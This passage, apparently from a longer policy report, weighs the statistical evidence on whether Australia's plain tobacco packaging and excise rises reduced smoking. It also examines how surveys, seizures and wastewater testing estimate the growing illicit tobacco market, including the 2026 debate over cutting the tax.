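Jann thought one year was probably too short to judge a measure that works by slowly changing the image of smoking. But over a longer period, there is less reason to believe that smoking would have followed its old trend without plain packaging. This problem also applies to Chipty's 34 months. Jann advised against withdrawing the papers, since other researchers could check and repeat the analysis, and suggested adding a note about the controversy.

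### One survey, two baselines

Diethelm, who had written the complaint for OxyRomandie, reanalysed the adult data with Farley. They did not have the survey data, so they took the monthly figures from Kaul and Wolf's published graphs and checked that these reproduced the original trend line.

Kaul and Wolf dropped the first 42 months of data because a single straight line fitted the whole period badly. Diethelm and Farley kept those months and used tobacco policy to explain why the decline in smoking was uneven. Their model has a background trend and separate steps for the smoke-free laws that most states introduced in 2006 and 2007, the 2010 tax rise and the 2012 packaging changes. They estimated that the packaging changes reduced smoking by 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 6.2%.

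They describe this as a fall in prevalence, but their model measures the odds of smoking (the number of smokers divided by the number of non-smokers). When about 18% of people smoke, a 3.7% fall in the odds lowers prevalence by about 0.55 percentage points, the same as Chipty's estimate.

The two sides got different answers from the same survey mainly because they used different baselines. Kaul and Wolf's trend line is steep because it covers the years of the smoke-free laws and the 25% tax rise. Extending it through 2013 assumes that smoking would have kept falling at that pace without any new measure. Diethelm and Farley estimate the effects of the earlier policies separately, which leaves a background decline of 1.7% a year, compared with 2.8% in a model with no policies. The 2013 figures are therefore further below their baseline than below Kaul and Wolf's.

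Diethelm and Farley's approach is more reasonable if the laws and the tax rise each reduced smoking once and then stopped adding to the decline. If those effects were still growing in 2013, the model overstates the effect of plain packaging. Jann also noticed that the monthly figures vary more than random sampling alone would cause. Diethelm and Farley's standard logistic regression does not allow for this, so their interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

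| Analysis of the Roy Morgan survey | Months after the change | Change in prevalence (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jann | 13 | −0.15 | −0.69 to +0.38 |
| Diethelm and Farley, converted from odds | 14 | −0.55 | −0.94 to −0.16 |
| Chipty | 34 | −0.55 | −1.01 to −0.095 |

The agreement between the last two rows is weaker evidence than it appears, because both analyses use the same survey and make similar assumptions about how policies affect smoking. If those assumptions are wrong, both estimates are wrong.

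The Roy Morgan survey included too few teenagers to show whether plain packaging affected their smoking. *The (Possible) Effect of Plain Packaging on the Smoking Prevalence of Minors* (Kaul and Wolf, 2014) found no evidence of an effect among those aged 14 to 17. But the survey covered only about 266 people of that age in an average month, of whom perhaps 15 smoked by 2013. *Re-analysing tobacco industry funded research on the effect of plain packaging* (Diethelm and Farley, 2017) applied a different method to this group and found a fall of 12.1%, with an interval from a 26.2% fall to a 4.8% rise. Even if a fall of that size was real and immediate, that test had only a 30% chance of detecting it. This evidence is therefore weakest for young people, even though stopping them from starting to smoke was a main purpose of plain packaging.

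### The comparison with New Zealand

All of these studies estimate what would have happened without plain packaging by extending Australia's own past trends. *The effectiveness of plain packaging in discouraging tobacco consumption in Australia* (Underwood, Sun and Welters, 2020) instead compares Australia with New Zealand, which is similar in many ways but did not introduce plain packs until 2018. It uses a difference-in-differences method, with data up to five years after the Australian change.

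Underwood and colleagues found no significant effect of plain packaging on smoking prevalence. Australian households spent less on tobacco than the comparison predicted, but smokers consumed more of it. Underwood's team attributes this to smokers switching brands. Once every pack looked the same, smokers had less reason to pay for an expensive brand, so they bought cheaper cigarettes and could afford more of them. The researchers recommend combining plain packs with taxes or minimum prices to prevent this.

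The increase that Underwood and colleagues report is relative to New Zealand. *Does Plain Packaging Regulation Reduce Smoking?* (2020), a post on a trade law blog, quotes them as saying that both prevalence and the amount smoked fell in Australia after 2012. The relative increase could mean that Australian smokers cut down less than they otherwise would have, or that something made New Zealanders cut down more. Newspapers could easily report this as plain packs making people smoke more.

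If tax rises reduced smoking in New Zealand while plain packs reduced it in Australia, the comparison between the two countries could show no difference even though both policies worked. In comments collected by Scimex's *Australia's plain tobacco packaging didn't reduce number of smokers*, the public health researcher Simon Chapman points out that New Zealand raised tobacco tax by 10% each January from 2011 to 2013. The last rise came a month after plain packs became compulsory in Australia, where tax did not rise in real terms until December 2013. Underwood and colleagues left price and tax out of their model because both were too closely correlated with the time trend.

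This objection is serious, but it is strongest for the first year. From December 2013 Australia was raising its own tobacco tax by 12.5% a year, so in the later part of a five-year study plain packaging should have looked more effective than it was. Because the model omits price, nobody can tell which distortion was larger.

The finding that smokers consumed more rests on weaker data than the finding on prevalence. Ron Borland, a psychologist who had advised the Australian government on plain packaging, objects that the researchers worked out the number of cigarettes per smoker from a survey of household spending, which does not record what each person smokes. The researchers' explanation also requires smoking to have become cheaper, but Australian smokers reported paying more in the first year and smoking about as many cigarettes as before. Some smokers did move to cheaper brands, but it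 is much less certain that this led anyone to smoke more.

Underwood and colleagues draw a lesson for governments considering plain packaging for alcohol, sugary food or fast food. They accept that nobody can predict how the policy would affect those products, but argue that it would need additional measures to stop people switching to substitutes. That advice is sensible even if their estimate for tobacco is wrong.

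### What happened to sales

Bonfrer, Chintagunta and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Sales Impact of Plain Packaging Regulation for Cigarettes*, also compared Australia with New Zealand but reached the opposite conclusion. From cigarette sales between January 2011 and December 2013, they estimated that plain packaging reduced Australian sales by 67 million cigarettes a month, or about 7.5%. They calculated that 135,000 average smokers would smoke that many in a month.

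The study by Bonfrer and colleagues has two advantages over the one by Underwood and colleagues. It controls for retail prices, which should remove most of the effect of New Zealand's tax rises, and it ends in the month when Australia's next big tax rise began. Controlling for price is awkward because companies set prices partly in response to demand. Bonfrer and colleagues tested whether this affected their result, and also tried a shorter period and a made-up policy date. These checks supported the result.

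Sales data also have the advantage that, unlike surveys, they do not depend on what smokers tell an interviewer. The new packs may have made smokers more embarrassed to admit that they smoke, in which case a survey would show a fall in smoking that had not happened. Sales data miss illicit tobacco, but a national survey of smokers found no increase in its use during the first 15 months of plain packs.

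Other sales figures are harder to interpret. Diethelm and Farley cite the Australian Treasury's finding that the amount of tobacco on which companies paid duty fell by 3.4% in 2013. Tobacco companies pointed to their steady wholesale shipments, but these are a poor guide to how much people smoked in that period, because the change of packaging required companies to send shops extra stock.

A 7.5% fall in sales is larger than Chipty's estimate, which amounts to a fall of about 3% in the number of smokers. Both could be right if the remaining smokers cut down by 4% or 5%. For someone who smokes 15 cigarettes a day, that is less than one cigarette a day, which a survey could easily miss.

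Bonfrer and colleagues also studied sales of individual brands in Australia. After plain packaging began, buyers of premium and mainstream brands became more sensitive to price, as expected if brands had become harder to tell apart. In convenience stores, however, price sensitivity fell in the short term. The researchers had no brand-level figures from New Zealand for comparison, so other changes in the market could explain these results. If plain packaging was the cause, a tax rise should reduce smoking more in a country with plain packs than in one without them.

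In both New Zealand comparisons, plain packs made smokers care less about brands and more about price. The two differ on whether smokers then bought fewer cigarettes or just cheaper ones.

### England

Evidence from a second country makes it less likely that a coincidence in Australia explains the results. Greenhalgh and Scollo describe a study of smoking in England between 2006 and 2019. It used segmented regression, which compares the trend before and after a policy begins to detect a sudden drop or a change of slope. Smoking prevalence fell more than expected when plain packaging was introduced and continued to decline afterwards.

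The effect of plain packaging is as hard to isolate in England as in Australia, because Britain introduced larger warnings, a minimum pack size and a minimum excise tax at around the same time. The minimum tax puts a floor under the price of cigarettes, as Underwood and colleagues had recommended. Sales of cheap factory-made cigarettes in Britain had been growing, but then stopped growing. Sales of rolling tobacco kept rising, but not enough to make up for the fall in cigarette sales.

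Another British study looked at what households bought. Some smokers switched to cheaper tobacco, but smokers also became more likely to switch to nicotine products without tobacco or to stop buying nicotine altogether. A study that measures only brand-switching, or only quitting, would miss part of how people respond when a product loses its branding.

### Who paid, and whether it matters

Wayne Hall, a researcher on substance use at the University of Queensland, told Scimex that every earlier evaluation came from either supporters of plain packaging or researchers funded by the tobacco industry, and that their findings matched their commitments. The studies of the Roy Morgan survey fit this description. The Australian government paid Chipty, Philip Morris paid Kaul and Wolf, and Diethelm belonged to an antismoking group.

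The two studies least connected to the original dispute contradict each other, so setting the partisan studies aside does not settle the question. Underwood and colleagues had no specific funding and declared no conflict of interest. Bonfrer and colleagues had university funding, although one of them had advised the Australian government on whether plain packs were likely to work.

Jann thinks industry funding does most damage before anyone analyses the data. A company chooses which studies to pay for and may withhold unwelcome results, so the published papers are biased as a group even if each one is competent. Governments that evaluate their own policies have some of the same incentives. The best protection is to publish the data and method. Kaul and Wolf's paper described both in detail, so critics could learn a good deal from it.

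Chapman instead cites the industry's reaction as evidence, saying that tobacco companies fought plain packaging harder than any other policy. Their opposition does not necessarily mean they expected fewer people to smoke. As Jann points out, a company also uses branding to win customers from its rivals and to keep them, so it would have reason to defend its logo even if plain packs had no effect on the total number of smokers. Owners of premium brands, for example, would fear the increase in price sensitivity that Bonfrer and colleagues found for those brands.

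### The World Trade Organization dispute

Governments argued over the same statistics at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Indonesia complained that Australia's law restricted trade more than necessary, and Chipty submitted evidence for Australia. In June 2018 a WTO panel rejected the complaints. It considered experiments on the appeal of the packs, surveys of smokers and the rival regressions, and concluded that plain packaging, together with Australia's other measures, helped reduce smoking.

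Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed. In June 2020 the WTO's Appellate Body criticised part of the panel's handling of the statistical evidence but upheld its conclusion. The ruling matters for other countries that want plain packs, but it is not another estimate of the packs' effect. The panel had to decide whether the law contributed to its aim, where a small contribution could be enough, and whether the complainants had shown that a less restrictive measure would work as well.

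### Costs and the range of possible effects

The law cost so little that even a small effect would make it worthwhile. The Australian Government put the cost to industry at A$73.87 million, all of it the temporary cost of changing over. That figure is uncertain because it rests largely on one manufacturer's submission, which officials could not verify. The government valued a 0.07-percentage-point fall in smoking prevalence, which is only 15,057 fewer smokers, at A$273 million.

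At that rate, the health benefits would cover the cost to industry if about 4,000 fewer people smoked, a fall in prevalence of about 0.02 percentage points. The lower end of Chipty's confidence interval is about five times as large. The calculation ignores lost profits and the enjoyment that some smokers got from branded packs, but even if the true cost were several times higher, a very small effect would justify the policy. Surveys cannot detect an effect that small, so a study that finds no significant effect cannot show that the policy was not worth its cost.

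The Australian studies of prevalence are compatible with plain packs and larger warnings together having reduced smoking by anywhere from zero to about one percentage point in the first three years. Half a point is a reasonable central estimate, though it depends heavily on one survey and on assumptions about the trend. Before the change, researchers asked more than 30 tobacco control experts how much plain packs alone would change adult smoking within two years, and the median forecast was a fall of one percentage point. The true combined effect was probably smaller than that, and the warnings caused an unknown part of it.

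## Studies of tobacco price rises and measurements of the illegal market

In 2010, economists knew much more about tobacco tax than anyone knew about plain packaging, because many countries had raised the tax repeatedly and there were decades of prices and sales to compare. For years the Australian rises seemed to work as expected. But so many smokers have since switched to untaxed cigarettes that figures from two official bodies now seem to contradict each other, with one showing far fewer smokers and the other far higher nicotine consumption.

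### From a tax rise to fewer cigarettes

An excise rise pushes up the retail price of tobacco, and some people then smoke less, quit or never start. The government controls only the tax, and companies can raise prices by more than the tax increase or absorb some of it themselves, as Tobacco in Australia's *Why increasing tobacco prices matters* explains.

Price elasticity is the percentage change in consumption that follows a 1% rise in price. *The impact of price increases on tobacco use in Australia* (Bayly and Scollo, 2019) reports that older Australian estimates cluster around −0.4, the average for rich countries. At that value, a 10% price rise cuts consumption by 4%. An official costing model for tobacco excise uses −0.5, according to an internal document on the freedom-of-information website Right to Know.

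The example below uses prices from March 2025, when a popular legal pack of 20 cost about $40, including $28.06 in excise (Chapman 2025, *Cheap illegal cigarettes save low income pack-a-day smokers over $9000 a year*). Australia's 10% sales tax also applies to the excise, and the example assumes that companies raise prices by exactly the amount of the tax increase.

| | 5% excise rise | 12.5% excise rise |
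|---|---|---|
| Extra excise on a pack | $1.40 | $3.51 |
| Extra cost including sales tax | $1.54 | $3.86 |
| New price of a $40 pack | $41.54 | $43.86 |
| Rise in price | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| Expected fall in consumption, elasticity −0.4 | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Expected fall in consumption, elasticity −0.5 | 1.9% | 4.8% |

When tobacco tax goes up, the price rises by a smaller percentage than the tax because the tax is only part of the price. The percentage rise in price is larger for cheap brands.

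Australia's 2010 tobacco tax rise increased recommended retail prices by 20%, which should have reduced consumption by 8% to 10%. The head of British American Tobacco in Australia told a Senate committee that the industry's volumes had fallen by about 10.2%. This is only a rough check on the prediction, because smoking was already declining and some of that fall would have happened without the tax.

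The 20% price rise was also larger than the tax alone can explain. A 25% excise rise would lift prices by 20% only if excise made up nearly three-quarters of the price. A government document, also on Right to Know, puts the share at 53% to 62% in September 2017, after several more big tax rises. Companies must have raised their own prices at the same time as the 2010 tax rise.

Nobody has a reliable recent estimate of price elasticity for Australia, because companies do not publish their sales or prices. Bayly and Scollo describe a 1999 study that estimated a long-run elasticity of −0.5 to −0.6 up to the early 1980s, but −3.0 for 1992 to 1996. Critics objected that the study relied on sales data and so had probably mistaken a shift to cheaper products for a fall in smoking. The same mistake is now much easier to make, because a smoker who switches to illegal cigarettes disappears from the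 legal sales figures without smoking less.

### The rises of 2010 and 2013

The main study of the big tax rises is *Smoking prevalence following tobacco tax increases in Australia between 2001 and 2017*, by Wilkinson, Scollo and colleagues (2019). They used the same Roy Morgan survey as Chipty and Philip Morris's researchers, but only the 480,815 respondents in the five largest state capitals between May 2001 and April 2017. They looked for a sudden drop in smoking and a change in its trend at the 25% rise of 2010 and at the first of the 12.5% rises, in December 2013. The annual rises were too close together to test separately.

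| Immediate change in prevalence (percentage points) | 25% rise, 2010 | First 12.5% rise, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All smoking | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| Factory-made cigarettes | −1.01 | −0.95 |
| Roll-your-own tobacco | +0.07 (not significant) | −0.32 (not significant) |
| All smoking, lower socioeconomic group | −1.63 | −2.33 |
| All smoking, higher socioeconomic group | −0.28 (not significant) | −0.43 (not significant) |

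The lower group is the bottom two-fifths of the population by income, education and occupation. Nearly all the immediate effect was in this group, as expected if people with less money respond more to price.

Smokers also switched to cheaper products. Use of roll-your-own tobacco had been falling slowly before 2010, but between the two tax rises it grew in the lower group by 0.05 points a month, or about 0.6 points a year. The growth stopped after December 2013. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that many smokers had already moved to the cheapest products by then, so the next rise left them little choice but to quit. That explanation assumes there was nothing cheaper to buy, which was more or less true in 2013.

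Oddly, a 12.5% rise had at least as large an immediate effect as a 25% rise. Wilkinson and colleagues think smokers were also reacting to the three further rises the government had already announced. But when they tested for a change in August 2013, the month of the announcement, they found no significant drop. If smokers were anticipating the later rises, they apparently didn't respond until the first rise took effect.

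The estimate may also include some of the effect of plain packaging, because the model allowed for only a temporary effect, from October to December 2012. It would have attributed any lasting effect to tax or to the background trend. Chipty's model included both policies as lasting changes and attributed a decline of about half a percentage point to packaging. The two models divide some of the same decline differently, so adding their estimates together could count part of it twice.

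The initial drop in smoking after the 2010 rise is more certain than how long the effect lasted. Smoking in the lower group had been falling by 0.029 points a month before the rise, but afterwards it stopped falling and may have increased slightly. At the estimated rates, after about 31 months the group's smoking rate would have been no lower than if its earlier trend had continued. The decline also slowed in the population as a whole, but this could be due to chance.

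The Australian researchers Jegasothy and Markham base a broader criticism on this kind of pattern. Their letter *Smoking prevalence following tobacco tax increases in Australia* (2024) responded to the study in the journal that had published it. In a newspaper article that Chapman quotes, they argue that smoking fell "at similar rates during periods with and without significant tax increases" and that tax therefore did little. Chapman answers that tobacco prices rose throughout the period, and that a high price discourages smoking even in years when it does not rise.

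The dispute over baselines applies here too, because the years before 2010 had no big tax rise but did have new smoke-free laws and restrictions on tobacco displays in shops. A similar decline after 2013 could mean that the tax rises had no effect, or that they replaced those laws as the main cause. The sudden drops are better evidence than the trends, because it is hard to think of another reason for smoking to fall in exactly those two months.

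Studies of smokers suggest that they had a real but brief reaction to the tax rise. Bayly and Scollo describe a survey in New South Wales in which 22% of smokers and recent quitters had stopped or tried to stop in May 2010, compared with 13% the month before. The rate returned to normal within three months. In Victoria, researchers questioned 491 smokers before the rise and again three months after it, when 15% no longer smoked. They estimated that a third to a half of these people had quit because of the tax. Those who kept smoking cut down only from 15.45 cigarettes a day to 15.02.

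There is less evidence on the later rises. Weekly sales in 32 shops in remote Aboriginal communities fell by 5.8% after the 2016 rise and 8.2% after the 2018 rise, but the 1.6% fall in 2017 could have been due to chance. Sales of roll-your-own tobacco grew there too. They dropped after the 2018 rise, when the government also raised the tax on loose tobacco closer to that on cigarettes, but then started growing again.

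### What the tax cost poorer smokers

A study described on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy used a survey that follows the same households over time to track smoking during a series of tax rises. Smoking fell from 19.0% in 2006 to 13.4% in 2022, and it fell in every socioeconomic group. But the gap between the most and least disadvantaged fifths of areas widened from 12.9 to 15.4 percentage points. If poorer smokers respond most to price, the tax rises should have narrowed that gap.

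Among households that bought tobacco, average yearly spending on it rose from $3,840 to $4,932. In 2022, these households spent 6.3% of their income on tobacco in the most disadvantaged areas, compared with 2.7% in the most advantaged.

The two findings are compatible. Tax rises can sharply reduce smoking among poorer people, while pressures such as stress and poor access to help with quitting slow the decline between rises. But many smokers on low incomes were still strongly addicted and spending a lot on cigarettes, so they had the strongest reason to buy illegal ones.

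### Smoking and illegal tobacco in 2025

Australia's national household survey covered more than 17,500 people aged 14 and over between June and December 2025. The AIHW, the government's health statistics agency, reports in *Daily smoking rates have fallen over the past 20 years* that 5.6% smoked daily, down from 8.3% in 2022–23 and 19.5% in 2001. About 1.3 million people smoked daily. Among adults the rate was 5.8%, close to the national target of 5% or less by 2030, according to the University of Sydney's *New data shows just 5.6 percent of Australians now smoke daily* (2026).

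By contrast, the share of Australian smokers who had recently used illicit tobacco rose from 10% in 2019 to 16.7% in 2022–23 and 34% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Australian smoking rate fell to new low in 2025* (2026). In 2025, 22.6% of smokers had bought branded packs without plain packaging or health warnings in the previous three months. More than half of those buyers got them from a tobacconist, so a large part of this trade takes place in ordinary shops.

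The survey is clearly good news if people did not switch to other nicotine products. Daily vaping stayed about level, at 3.6%, and the share of people who had used any nicotine product in the past year fell from 17.4% to 15.2%. The share who had never smoked rose to 68.7%. Gartner (2026), a tobacco researcher, had already pointed out to the New South Wales Parliament that this share grew between 2019 and 2022–23, while illegal cigarettes spread. Cheap illegal cigarettes do not seem to have brought in a new generation of smokers so far.

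### How much legal sales can tell us

*Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (2025), the first national assessment of the illegal market, shows a large fall in legal sales. Companies cleared 3,975 tonnes of tobacco through customs in 2024–25, 3,695 tonnes (about 48%) less than two years earlier. A fall in legal sales shows a fall in smoking only if the illegal share of the market stays the same.

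Suppose that people smoke 100 units of tobacco, of which 10 are illegal. If legal sales then halve, from 90 to 45, and people still smoke 100 units, the illegal share rises from 10% to 55%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 90 | 45 |
| Illegal | 10 | 55 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Illegal share | 10% | 55% |

Total consumption has not fallen at all. It equals legal sales divided by the legal share of the market, and 45 ÷ 0.45 is 100, the same as before. A difference of a few percentage points in the estimated illegal share determines whether the policy seems to have worked. If the illegal share were 50% instead of 55%, the total would be 90, a fall of a tenth. At 60% it would be 112.5, and at 69% it would be 145.

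The same arithmetic applies to any restricted product if people can find a substitute. A company's chatbot usage figures would not show how many users had moved to another chatbot.

### Four ways to measure an illegal market

Surveys of whether people smoke and what they buy can count smokers wherever they get their cigarettes, and can distinguish teenagers from adults and rich from poor. But they depend on honest answers, and they measure the number of smokers better than how much those people smoke. Smokers may also not know that a cheap pack is illegal.

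Seizure figures are exact, but they alone don't show whether the illegal market has grown, because a rise can reflect more smuggling, better enforcement or both. Authorities seized a record 2,244 tonnes in 2024–25, compared with 478 tonnes in 2016–17. In 2025–26 the Australian Border Force seized over 2.2 billion cigarettes and 586.7 tonnes of loose tobacco, according to its *Record seizures highlight intensified crackdown on illicit tobacco*. The year before, it seized more cigarettes, 2.53 billion, but less loose tobacco.

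The Australian Taxation Office estimated that about 25% of tobacco was illicit in 2023–24. It put the resulting tax gap, the difference between the tax it would collect if everyone paid and the tax it does collect, at $3.2 billion. *The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, a document by the conservative opposition parties' Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco, reports these figures and adds that the Taxation Office is reviewing its method because it may miss much of the market.

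Estimates of the tax lost to illegal sales also exaggerate what better enforcement could recover. The ITEC Commissioner estimates that sellers evaded between $7.7 billion and $11.8 billion in excise in 2024–25, assuming that every illegal cigarette would otherwise have been bought legally. Many people who buy illegal packs at $15 would buy fewer or none at the legal price of $40.

Researchers can estimate illegal tobacco use from wastewater, without relying on people to answer questions honestly. The body turns nicotine into other substances that pass into the sewers, where chemists can measure them and estimate how much nicotine a town has consumed. Researchers then subtract legal sales to find how much was illegal. This method cannot count users, because ten light smokers may leave the same trace as one heavy smoker. A basic nicotine test also cannot distinguish cigarettes from vapes or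 nicotine patches.

*National Wastewater Surveillance of Illicit Tobacco and Vaping Use Trends in Australia* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguished tobacco from other sources of nicotine by measuring anabasine, a substance found in tobacco that serves as a marker for smoking, as well as nicotine. Between 2017 and 2023, total nicotine use per person stayed level, but nicotine from tobacco fell by 28% (95% interval 13% to 40%). The share of nicotine from vapes and medicinal products rose from about 5% to 26%.

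The researchers estimated that total tobacco use fell from 14,650 to 10,300 tonnes, while illegal tobacco rose from 1,350 to 3,400 tonnes, or from about 9% to 33% of the market. They calculated the illegal amount by subtracting legal sales from total use. Because no public sales figures were good enough, they had to use figures from a report funded by the tobacco industry. In the earlier years, they had anabasine measurements for only about 22% of the population. However, the estimated decline in total use does not depend on the industry's figures, and it agrees with the household survey for those years.

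### The official estimates

The ITEC Commissioner's widely quoted range of 50% to 60% for the illegal share in 2024–25 is inferred, not measured directly. Her office started from the Taxation Office's estimate for 2022–23, looked at how far legal imports had fallen since then, and made three different assumptions about total consumption. The illegal share would be 50% if consumption had kept falling, 55% if it had stayed level, and 60% if it had risen. The office checked the results against wastewater and Treasury figures, but the 55% estimate is not evidence that smoking has stopped falling, because it assumes stable consumption.

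The higher figure comes from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Household consumption of illicit tobacco and nicotine products* (2026), an experimental study based on wastewater from 60 treatment plants, which serve about 60% of the population. It estimates that total nicotine consumption rose by almost 40% between 2017 and 2025, or 22% per person, and that most of the rise came after 2021. It also estimates that illicit sources supplied 80% of all nicotine consumed in 2025.

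The ABS figure of 80% includes vapes, nicotine pouches and other products that the commissioner left out. For the same products and period as the commissioner's report, the ABS figure is 69%. Much of the gap between 80% and the commissioner's 55% therefore comes from differences in what the two bodies counted, although in political debate the two figures are often presented as growth in the market within months.

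| Estimate of the illicit share | Period | Share | Products covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2017 | 9% | tobacco |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | 33% | tobacco |
| Taxation Office | 2023–24 | about 25% | tobacco |
| ITEC Commissioner | 2024–25 | 50–60% | tobacco |
| ABS, on the commissioner's scope | 2024–25 | 69% | tobacco |
| ABS | 2025 | 80% | all nicotine |

### Fewer smokers but more nicotine

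The household survey and the ABS study cover much of the same period and appear to contradict each other, partly because the survey counts users while the ABS study measures nicotine. Chapman (2026), a long-standing campaigner for tobacco control, argues that the remaining users are probably consuming more each. Newer vapes deliver much more nicotine, and young adults have taken up pouches. The ABS says it cannot tell whether more people are using tobacco or existing smokers are using more.

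This explanation works well for vaping but less well for cigarettes. The ABS attributes most of the growth to illicit tobacco. The Bunbury Herald's *Australia nicotine consumption skyrockets 40 per cent since 2017* gives some of the quarterly figures, which are best read as kilograms of nicotine:

| | March quarter 2022 | December quarter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal tobacco | 3,345 | 1,241 |
| Illicit tobacco | 1,707 | 5,143 |
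| All nicotine | 5,244 | 8,030 |

On these figures, nicotine intake from tobacco rose by 26%. The household survey found that the number of smokers fell from 1.8 million to 1.3 million over roughly the same years. If both are right, the average smoker's intake rose by about 75%. An increase of that size in less than four years is hard to believe, even though cheap cigarettes might well lead people to smoke more.

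The ABS total for nicotine is more trustworthy than its split between products. The ABS has good data on legal tobacco, but it has to use a statistical model to divide the rest between illicit cigarettes, vapes and other products. Its figures for early 2022 attribute only about 4% of nicotine to products other than tobacco. Wang and colleagues, who had a chemical marker for tobacco, estimated that a year later the share was about a quarter.

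The survey has a weakness too, because many smokers probably did not admit to buying illegal tobacco or did not know that they had. If only 34% of smokers used illicit tobacco and it made up 55% of all tobacco, those smokers would have to smoke at least 2.4 times as much on average as the others, even if they never bought a legal pack. For an illicit share of 69%, they would have to smoke at least 4.3 times as much.

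That does not mean they also denied smoking. Chapman points out that the police do not prosecute people for having a few illegal packs, that buyers are open about it, and that the same survey has asked about illegal drugs for decades. State surveys and the Roy Morgan data also show smoking falling. Still, surveys can miss people as well as collect false answers, and heavy smokers may be less willing to take part than they once were.

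The number of smokers has probably fallen, though perhaps by less than the survey suggests, and total nicotine use has probably risen. Whether total tobacco use rose or fell after 2023 is unknown. Laboratories could find out by testing recent wastewater for anabasine, as Wang and colleagues did for earlier years.

### The argument over cutting the tax

In September 2026 the Coalition proposed to cut tobacco excise by 80%, arguing that the tax now does more harm than good. Legal prices have almost tripled since 2016, while the illegal trade has brought firebombings, extortion and murder. UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, reports that excise revenue peaked at about $16 billion in 2019–20 and that the federal budget forecast $3.56 billion for 2026–27. The Centre for Independent Studies makes a similar case, accepting that the policy seemed to work for many years but arguing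 that it has reached "a breaking point".

The Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco also warns that smoking will "continue to rise" under the present policy. The household survey contradicts that, and the wastewater data cannot confirm it. But the argument about crime does not depend on smoking rates, because a high tax makes smuggling profitable whether or not it also makes people quit.

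Opponents of the cut blame weak enforcement. *Cutting the Tobacco Excise Won't Stop the Illegal Trade* (Economics for Health, 2026), by three public health researchers, describes the crisis as a failure of tax administration. Britain raised its tobacco taxes and still reduced the illegal share of the market from 16.9% in 2005–06 to 12% in 2024–25. It tracks packs through the supply chain, marks them so that officials can spot fakes, and has spent more on its tax and border agencies. After Canada cut its tobacco taxes in 1994, many young people took up smoking, and the illegal trade grew again in the 2000s.

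Australian enforcement has been patchy. New South Wales and Victoria only recently began to license tobacco shops. Generation Vape's *Illicit tobacco use by Australian young adults in 2026* (2026), a report from a project that studies young people's nicotine use, calls the laws on the sale and supply of tobacco weak compared with those on advertising and packaging. Businesses face fines of $40,000 in Western Australia and $1.7 million in Victoria, according to the University of Queensland's *Could making tobacco cheaper actually cut down smoking rates*. The Straits Times' *Australian state cracks down on illegal tobacco shops as nicotine use surges* (2026) reports that Victoria introduced a bill in June 2026 to let police close shops that sell illegal tobacco.

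Britain has held down its illegal market through enforcement despite a high tax, but British smugglers have less to gain than Australian ones. Economics for Health puts the British tax at about 88 Australian cents per cigarette, compared with $1.55 in Australia. No country has shown that enforcement can hold down an illegal market at Australia's tax after criminal groups have already taken more than half the market.

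Border seizures alone are unlikely to control the illegal market. According to the ITEC Commissioner's figures, authorities seized about a quarter to just over a third of all illicit tobacco in 2024–25, and the rest was still cheap and easy to find.

The illegal market grew fastest after the steepest tax rises ended in 2020, when the tax was going up much more slowly, so the timing does not fit a simple tax explanation either. The steep rises created a large price gap, which suppliers may have needed several years to exploit. The ITEC Commissioner lists the price gap as one of several causes; the others include easy access, efficient smuggling networks and low penalties.

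Whether an 80% excise cut would work depends on how much it narrowed the gap between legal and illegal prices. Excise is $1.55 per cigarette, or $31 for a pack of 20, so the cut would lower the price by about $27, including sales tax. Chapman gives typical 2026 prices of $50 for a legal pack and $10 to $15 for an illegal one. The legal pack would then cost about $23, still well above the illegal price, although the cheapest legal brands would come closer. Some smokers would pay a little more to buy from a legitimate shop, but illegal sellers pay no tax and could cut their prices too.

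A tax cut large enough to close the gap would make smoking cheaper for everyone who still pays the full price. The ITEC Commissioner warns that competing with the illegal market on price could undo decades of progress. This risk is smaller than it was in 2019, because so many smokers already pay $15 or less. As Ron Borland argues in the University of Queensland's collection of expert views, people quit in response to the lowest price they can easily find, not the average price. For a smoker with an illegal tobacconist nearby, the tax no longer determines that price.

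Cutting the tax to a fifth of its present rate would almost certainly not bring back the lost revenue. Legal sales would have to grow fivefold for the tax to raise as much as it does now. If 69% of tobacco is illicit, replacing every illegal cigarette with a legal one would only about triple legal sales.

Both sides are therefore partly right, because the tax made illegal cigarettes worth smuggling and weak enforcement let shops sell them openly. A government could enforce the law harder while freezing or modestly reducing the tax, but no study shows what combination would work. Cancer Council Australia's *New ABS estimates on illicit nicotine show need for urgent enforcement crackdown* calls for tougher enforcement and more spending on reducing demand, which would at least do no harm if the diagnosis were wrong.

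### Whether plain packaging fed the illegal market

The national survey of smokers found no increase in smokers buying on the black market in the first 15 months of plain packaging, although tobacco companies had warned that plain packs would be easy to counterfeit and would drive them there. Later estimates also count against a large effect. In 2017, when plain packs had been compulsory for more than four years, illicit sources supplied 9% of tobacco according to Wang and colleagues, and 12% of nicotine according to the ABS.

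Britain, which also has plain packs, provides a second test. The official estimate of the illegal share of its cigarette market was 10.5% in 2023–24, according to *New official estimate of the illicit tobacco market* by the British antismoking charity ASH. Industry-funded estimates are much higher. The trade magazine Asian Trader reports that the accounting firm KPMG, working for Philip Morris, put counterfeit and smuggled cigarettes at 32.3% of British consumption in 2025. The two figures are for different years and were calculated differently, but a gap this large is a good reason to check who paid for an estimate before using it.

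None of these studies isolates the effect of packaging after 2013, when the tax began to rise every year. Plain packs could have contributed a little by making smokers care less about brands and more about price, as both comparisons with New Zealand suggested. The price gap explains the size and timing of the illegal market's growth much better.

The illegal market has weakened plain packaging. Most illegal packs have neither plain packaging nor Australian health warnings, so smokers who switch to them get branded packs again, at less than half the price of legal ones. More than a fifth of Australian smokers bought such packs over three months in 2025. Tobacco tax was meant to reinforce the packaging law, but it has helped to undo the law's effect on these smokers.

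## Experiments that change feeds, autoplay, time limits and default settings

Researchers can study apps with randomised trials, which nobody could run on Australia's packaging law or tobacco tax. Most of these trials concern social media and video, not chatbots. A few also recorded whether people switched to other apps, which is comparable to smokers switching to illegal cigarettes.

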